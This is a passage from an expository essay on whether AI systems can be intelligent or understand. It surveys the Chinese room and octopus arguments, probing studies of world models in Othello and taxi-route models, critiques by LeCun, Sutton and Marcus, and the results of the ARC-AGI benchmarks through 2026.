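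The proof connects this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true.

1. Anyone with an efficient method for Dr Ingenia's task could solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. They would run the method on the labelled strings several times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings. If the best one beats chance, a perfect program exists.
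2. No efficient method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. So no efficient method solves Dr Ingenia's task.

Premise 2 relies on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara that the puzzle is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. The premise therefore needs the assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. That assumption implies that P differs from NP, and nobody has proved or refuted either statement. The proof doesn't need the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems take exponential time.

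The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in premise 1. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, he points out that the examples change partway through the argument. Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on those strings, and then it would not help solve the puzzle. If the task instead requires a method that works on every such pattern, the theorem holds, but it shows only that no efficient method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

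Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no one can feasibly train a network to classify those images, although researchers did so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that nobody has shown this. A learner couldn't predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but predicting them isn't an interesting part of being human-like. The task may also become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for why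 some learning methods suit some kinds of data especially well. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

No system built by 2026 could contradict the theorem, because it concerns how the required computing resources grow as situations get longer without limit. But van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard" in the formula, even for single capacities such as language. This is hard to believe. Only a minute fraction of all possible 200-character strings would be a sensible reply to a given question, so the chance level is practically zero, yet language models give sensible replies most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that rigorous tests always expose differences between AI systems and people. Even if they do, a system can differ from people in many ways and still perform far above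 chance.

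## Whether handling symbols amounts to understanding

John Searle attacks "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Unlike the arguments so far, his sets no limit on what machines could do, and he has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind, which he calls "weak AI". If he is right, no benchmark score, however high, could show that a machine understands.

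### The Chinese room

Searle had in mind Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

To test whether this is understanding, Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions, along with rules in English for matching some shapes with others. He follows the rules and hands back more shapes, which the people outside read as answers as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he understands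 only the English stories.

The argument has five steps:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. A person could run any program by hand.
3. The person would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. If the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
5. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

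The systems reply is that step 4 is wrong because the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the Chinese one would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and that his opponents assume what they need to prove.

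But the burden of proof is on Searle, because he claims that *no* program is enough for understanding. He has to rule out understanding in the second subsystem, and the man's own ignorance doesn't rule it out, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do. Searle's better objection is that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough, the stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. Defenders of the systems reply therefore have to specify which programs produce understanding and why.

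The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to real hamburgers. Searle points out that people who make this reply already concede that symbol handling alone is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

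According to the brain-simulator reply, a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and denying that the program understands Chinese would mean denying that the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the program with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He also thinks brains are machines and that Martians made of different stuff might understand too, but he doesn't identify the causal power that a program lacks.

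The argument rests on intuition at steps 3 and 4. Searle calls it "quite obvious" that he would not understand the stories, and few people disagree about the man. It is much less obvious that nothing else would understand, and people's intuitions may be unreliable when the system is very large. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Someone who did one operation a second would need over 6,000 years to produce one token. People picture a man in a room with a few books, which is a far smaller system. This difference is a reason to distrust the feeling that the system obviously couldn't understand, though it doesn't show that it does.

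### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, adapted the argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding "Open the window!" means recovering that intention from the words. They conclude that a model trained only on text "cannot in principle" learn meaning, because its training data doesn't include speakers' intentions.

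They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it passes as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, the octopus can't give any useful help.

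Searle assumed that the room's answers would be perfect. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will eventually fail, which makes their claim easier to test. When they tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots usually answer such practical questions sensibly. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it seems, because the octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas language models have been trained on a great deal of text about bears and weapons. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) drops the prediction and describes an octopus whose impersonation nobody ever detects. That version is harder to refute, but only because, like Searle's room, it predicts no failure.

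In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its slogan when they called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that combine words by how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. Turing had used the same image in 1950, in a remark quoted by Rapaport, when he said that an oral examination can show whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

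The slogan blurs the claim that text alone could never teach a system what words mean with the claim that existing models haven't learned it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out how strict the first claim is. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program that builds a rich model of the world and consults it to interpret each sentence still works without meaning if it built that model from language alone. No discovery about the inside of a text-only model could refute this claim. Yet researchers have cited it as a reason to adjust their training methods, as if it described a fault that better training on text could fix.

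Text may reveal more about meaning than Bender and Koller suppose. They say that the octopus cannot recover what speakers intend without some way to form and test hypotheses about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) replies that a capable enough reader of text can form hypotheses about what produced it, much as scientists do about microscopic things they can't observe. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that models trained separately on different kinds of data develop similar internal structures, which suggests that much of meaning can be recovered without the senses.

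The claim about text alone also covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings. Developers now train many models on images as well, and train them further by reinforcement on whether their answers work. Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and imagine a model trained only on source code. An agent that runs programs and reads the results has access to both the code and what it does. By their definition, it could learn what code means, even if it could not learn what "coconut" means.

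### What researchers find inside the models

Whether existing models merely parrot text depends partly on what happens inside them. A network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it produces a prediction. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to extract a fact from these numbers, such as where a piece is on a game board. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the numbers and check whether the prediction changes as it would if the network used the information.

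The classic experiment used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because a version trained on games with just three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

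A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with a 1.7% error rate, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe reported one changed square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. In 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that a far simpler edit, adding a single vector at each layer, could also change the network's representation of the board.

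A newer case is more instructive because the model seemed to fail. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the team reconstructed from its routes was a tangle, and the model did much worse when forced to take detours. They concluded that it was far from having learned the real street map.

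Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found a good map. They computed a vector for each intersection by taking the model's average activations there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these vectors to read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time.

They then changed the taxi's location inside the model. They picked two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination, but in different directions. After a ride had brought the taxi to one of them, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the other's. If the model used its map, it should now choose the correct turn for the new location. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with vectors for random intersections. They had used these 200 cases to choose the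 strength of the edit, so a wider test is stronger evidence. Across all 24,877 suitable cases, the average probability of the correct turn rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

The model's activations also encoded the direction of the destination, something like a compass. When Beckmann and colleagues set this to a direction they chose, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

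The model lost track of the taxi's position because its vectors for 4,516 intersections overlap, since most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. On a typical test the destination was 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. Late in such rides, the signal for the taxi's position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could overwhelm it. The model might then choose a turn that existed only at the wrong intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues kept boosting the correct signal, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which suggests that much of the trouble came from losing track of the taxi's position rather than from a faulty map.

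The experiment shows that it is unsafe to infer from a model's mistakes that it has learned only surface patterns. It is no safer to conclude from success that a model has learned a map. A network of the same size, trained on nearly shortest routes instead of random ones, avoided illegal turns on about three quarters of the test rides, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 17.1% of intersections from the network.

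### What a sceptic can still say

These experiments refute the claim that next-token training can produce only lists of word correlations. They don't show how much more than correlations a large language model learns, since its subject matter is far messier than a board or a street grid. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model deals with a finite set of places and fixed rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on larger models and calls the matter contested, noting that LeCun thinks such models lack a world model in principle. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models represent game states and geographical coordinates internally but often lose track of a situation over several steps.

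Even with better evidence, a philosophical doubt would remain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that matching structures are easy to find, because almost anything matches something. A structure inside a system represents the world only if the system uses the match and the match explains its success at a task. Rats, for example, have cells that fire when the animal is in particular places, and the links between these cells may help the rat plan routes.

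Language models are an especially difficult case because their task seems to concern text. Words for similar colours produce similar activations in models that have never seen a colour. The models could be representing colours, or only how people use colour words, which happens to reflect the similarities between colours. Williams thinks it possible that text-only models represent the real world, but wants evidence that their match with the world, and not just with the text, explains what they do.

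The edited taxi rides meet part of this demand, because they show that the model uses its map. A sceptic can reply that the map only records which turns may follow which, and that the model has no experience of streets. This is hard to refute, since a perfect map of the permitted sequences would contain the same connections as a map of the streets. Which kind of map it is also makes no difference to the turn the model chooses next.

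Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, prefer to distinguish levels of understanding rather than ask whether models understand or not. They think such findings make the view that models merely imitate "increasingly untenable", but that models also differ from people in running many different mechanisms in parallel. Others doubt that internal models are the right evidence. *Beyond World Models* (2025) questions whether tracking objects and how they change amounts to human-like understanding. Ali Hasan, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes a similar complaint about defenders of AI who say that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. He says this conflicts with Searle's argument, which they never address.

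Hasan is right that prediction doesn't answer Searle. An internal map wouldn't either, because the man in the room could follow rules for updating the map without knowing what it represented. The experiments are therefore relevant to whether current models are parrots, but they don't affect Searle's argument.

### Understanding and consciousness

The Chinese room may persuade people partly because the man has no *experience* of understanding Chinese, and they readily conclude that there is no understanding. Being conscious usually means having experiences, so that there is something it feels like to be you. Searle thinks understanding and consciousness go together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those who reject this link could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be conscious and understand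 no language.

Intelligence is different again. In October 2026 the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block, whose lookup-table machine appeared earlier, published an essay in *Nature*. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, hold that intelligence is not enough for experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, quotes their conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and sets out their three lines of argument:

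- Intelligence and consciousness are different things. Fluent language tempts people to see a mind in a chatbot, but hardly anyone sees one in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.
- There are reasons to doubt computational functionalism, which Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines broadly as the view that computation is sufficient for consciousness.
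- On some theories, consciousness depends on what a system is made of, so that the same computation might be conscious in a brain and not in a chip.

Fleming, who studies consciousness, objects to how they separate intelligence from consciousness. They count anything that consists in "doing, or performing functions" as intelligence. But scientists study consciousness in people largely through functions, such as the ability to monitor one's own thoughts. If such abilities in a machine count only as intelligence, no experiment on what a machine can do could be evidence that it is conscious. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on biology but planning and imagination don't.

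His objection weakens the case against conscious AI but does not undermine the distinction, which many experts accept in some form. Pillay (2026), in *Why Experts Can't Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind*, reports that current AI arguably has a mind in the minimal sense of having cognitive abilities, while the evidence that it is conscious is much weaker. Even if Seth and colleagues are right about consciousness, AI could still become far more intelligent than people.

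### Research without understanding

Self-improvement depends on performance, so Searle's argument doesn't rule out AI doing AI research. Suppose the symbols that come into his room are records of a failed training run, and the ones he hands back are code for a better training method. Searle can't object that the code would be worse than an expert's, because his argument assumes the room's output is as good as a person's.

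Bender and Koller's argument could matter more, because it implies that a system that can't connect words with things will make mistakes. It might design a chip factory badly, for example. But much AI research consists of writing programs, running them and measuring the results, all of which an agent can do inside a computer. The gap between symbols and what they stand for is unusually small in this kind of work.

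The taxi model raises a more practical worry. It had a good map but still went wrong on rides much longer than those it had trained on. Research regularly involves unfamiliar problems, so an AI that does research and has the same weakness might do well on routine experiments but fail on new ideas. Its developers could check for this by testing its ideas, without first settling whether it understood them.

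## What today's methods are said to lack

Many critics of language models accept that a machine could be intelligent but think today's models lack some ingredient. They predict what will go wrong without it, so their claims, unlike Searle's argument, can be tested against later systems. The four best-known critics each name a different ingredient.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks today's methods lack a world model, an internal simulator that predicts how actions will change the world. He argues that text contains too little information about how the world responds to actions. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes by sight, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. People born blind grow up just as intelligent,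 so visual data can't be essential, but touch and movement also teach a child how objects behave.

LeCun also argues that models that produce one token at a time are bound to drift into error. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, whereas current models often check their work and revise it.

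His alternative, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that has to predict the pixels anyway tends to produce a blurry average of the possible futures. JEPA predicts a summary of the scene instead:

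1. A network called an encoder turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s(x), its abstract state.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and an action a, and predicts the state that will follow.
3. The encoder turns the scene y that really follows into s(y), and training reduces the distance between the two, D(Pred(s(x), a), s(y)).

Because the comparison is between states, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the ripples on a pond. But it could also leave out everything by giving every scene the same numbers, which would make the predictions accurate but useless. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as a penalty when the states vary too little. To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one that ends closest to the goal state. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

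In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, then LeCun's employer, tested this on robots. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the model could control arms in laboratories not included in its training data. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts, but for these tasks people also had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

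LeCun still held this view in May 2026, when he was working on a different kind of system at AMI Labs. The Decoder notes that he has long considered child-like learning a precursor of true intelligence. His usual examples are a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks, and a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Computer-generated proofs and programs don't count against his view, because they require no knowledge of how physical objects move. But V-JEPA 2 was also very far from clearing a table, so it isn't yet clear that his alternative can supply what he says is missing.

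### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to what language models learn from. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they mimic people, who do have a model of the world, and never find out what happens when they act. An animal predicts what will follow and corrects the prediction when something else happens. Sutton's own method for this, temporal-difference learning, uses the rule

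V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from situation s onwards, r is what it receives on the way to the next situation s′, α sets how fast it learns, and γ discounts later rewards. The same rule works for estimating time. Suppose a driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Ten minutes later the traffic is bad and the driver expects another 40, for a total of 50. The first estimate now looks 20 minutes too low. With α at one half and no discounting, the driver raises it to 40 minutes without waiting for the trip to end.

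Language models get some experience of this kind when developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But this training normally stops before release, so an agent that a company has used for a year still has the same weights it started with.

Continuing to train the network doesn't solve the problem, because the network can gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units prevented this decline, but methods that work on small networks may not work on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

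As a substitute, developers let the agent take notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play unfamiliar games without instructions. They test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 out of 100 on a competition's public leaderboard, even though its weights don't change during play.

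So a model can learn a new game without learning in Sutton's sense. But notes may not be enough for a job that takes a person years to master, since much of what an expert learns is hard to write down. Some people who build language models have made the same complaint as Sutton, including Oriol Vinyals of Google in May 2026.

### Reliable use of symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at applying a rule to all inputs, including those unlike their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discusses a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from only even examples, which all end in 0. When given the odd number 1111, it produced 1110. A person would notice that the output always equals the input. The network had adjusted the connections to each output digit separately, and nothing in its training had required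 a 1 in the last place. Marcus proposes a hybrid, called neurosymbolic AI, in which a network handles perception and a system of explicit symbols and rules handles reasoning.

Marcus saw strong support for this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room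 for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the AI model Claude Opus as first author. He made three points:

- The models had to print every move, and on large puzzles some of them said that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people can't all get across under the rules with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures.
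- When he asked models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they wrote a correct one.

Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. His point about the boat was correct, but length explains less than he suggested, because a list of 255 moves takes a few thousand tokens and Apple allowed up to 64,000. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated Apple's experiments. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

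The models of early 2025 therefore did fail on the Tower of Hanoi, because they couldn't carry out a long procedure without a slip, which people are also bad at. Later that year Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got language models to solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They gave the models the strategy, had a fresh copy of the model work out each move, and took votes among several copies to catch errors. This is also a practical answer to LeCun's formula, since a system that corrects its errors at each step need not accumulate them. Marcus would still object that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle without voting.

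By September 2026, testers of OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra had seen it write down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact symbolic shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for such models. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

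Marcus has a point about symbols. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver with no neural network, and combining it with a neural solver worked better than using either alone. The agents in Frieder's system also write and test small programs, which apply their rules exactly, whatever the input. But the network in these agents learned to write programs from data, and nobody had to build a separate reasoning system into it. That fits Marcus's original proposal less well than Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general learning methods with enough compute keep beating systems built around people's own ideas about thinking.

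### Adapting to novelty: the ARC tests

François Chollet argues that today's methods lack the ability to deal with problems unlike any in their training data. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. He says a model trained only to predict text retrieves and blends patterns it has already seen, and a larger model does the same with more patterns. In 2019 he published the ARC puzzles with his definition of intelligence, and they have since become the best-documented test of any predicted gap in AI's abilities.

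A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. An easy rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles require no language or outside knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

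For years, making models larger barely raised their scores. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. It had trained on the public puzzles, but not on those in the test.

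ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. That May, Chollet and his co-authors reported in their paper *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3%. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner of the 2025 competition, which restricts entrants' hardware, scored 24%. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was above 90% on both versions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The competition's winning score that December was 91.25%.

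The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

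The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a fairly typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI gets

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels weigh more, and an agent that never finishes the last of five levels can get at most two thirds of the marks for that game.

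When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two slightly later models, both of which also scored below 1%. In one common failure, a model understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the 100% score along with users' complaints about the model's faults.

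| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3%, on easier public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the adapted setup changes

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI looked into this in July, when its strongest model did badly on games that people find easy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

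OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that in ARC Prize's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored on the standard setup at maximum effort.

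That article's headline goes too far, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory settings in July and reached only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the later gain on the adapted setup came from a better model. The adapted setup also contains no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet uses the same criterion. He rules out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

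Custom software can give a misleading picture of what a model can do. With a setup that a research team had designed around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. In July they reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same games with the standard setup. Their result shows that the models could already do much of the reasoning when people organised it for them. By September, GPT-6 Astra was organising its reasoning without such help.

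The standard score is probably too strict for a fair comparison with people, since no human player forgets every thought after each move. It is still a useful measure of how well a model can pick out what it will need later. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that measure with about 80%.

### Whether the gap has closed

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The claim that humans can solve every game means only that some humans can. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

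But actions are a narrow measure of efficiency. The best run by GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a person can finish most of them within about 20 minutes. The score also doesn't account for what the model learned beforehand, although Chollet's definition of intelligence counts prior knowledge and experience against a system. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses for them, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

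The private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training less effective but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained Astra. The 100% score therefore shows that the model can work out unfamiliar games of this general kind, but not how far this ability extends.

This is still a serious problem for anyone who says language models can't handle novelty. LeCun said in May that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. That describes ARC-AGI-3 rather well, and he said it before any model had reached even 10% on the standard setup. He could answer that a grid with 16 colours is far simpler than a kitchen, which would defend his claim about the physical world but not his broader claim about new problems.

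Chollet was right that models lacked something if they only predicted text, without reasoning at length before answering. Such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But he overestimated how long it would take to add what was missing. After Astra's first result, he said he had expected a leading model to master the third version in about a year, and that it had taken half that time.

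Critics accuse François Chollet of changing his standard after an AI system met it. In 2019 he wrote that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", but after o3's success he called it the simplest possible test and said it reveals little about how intelligent a system is. ARC Prize says openly that each version targets whatever gap remains between AI and people. Evidence of training on similar puzzles is a fair reason to replace a test, but a weaker reason to reinterpret a pass after the fact.

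In late 2026 Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, still denies that a perfect score amounts to AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Its designers will have to decide in advance what counts as a new idea. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Faisal reports that ARC Prize classes this as working exhaustively through a problem that people had already stated precisely. But most mathematicians work on problems that someone else has stated, and few people would deny that their work involves invention.

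## The case that current systems are already intelligent

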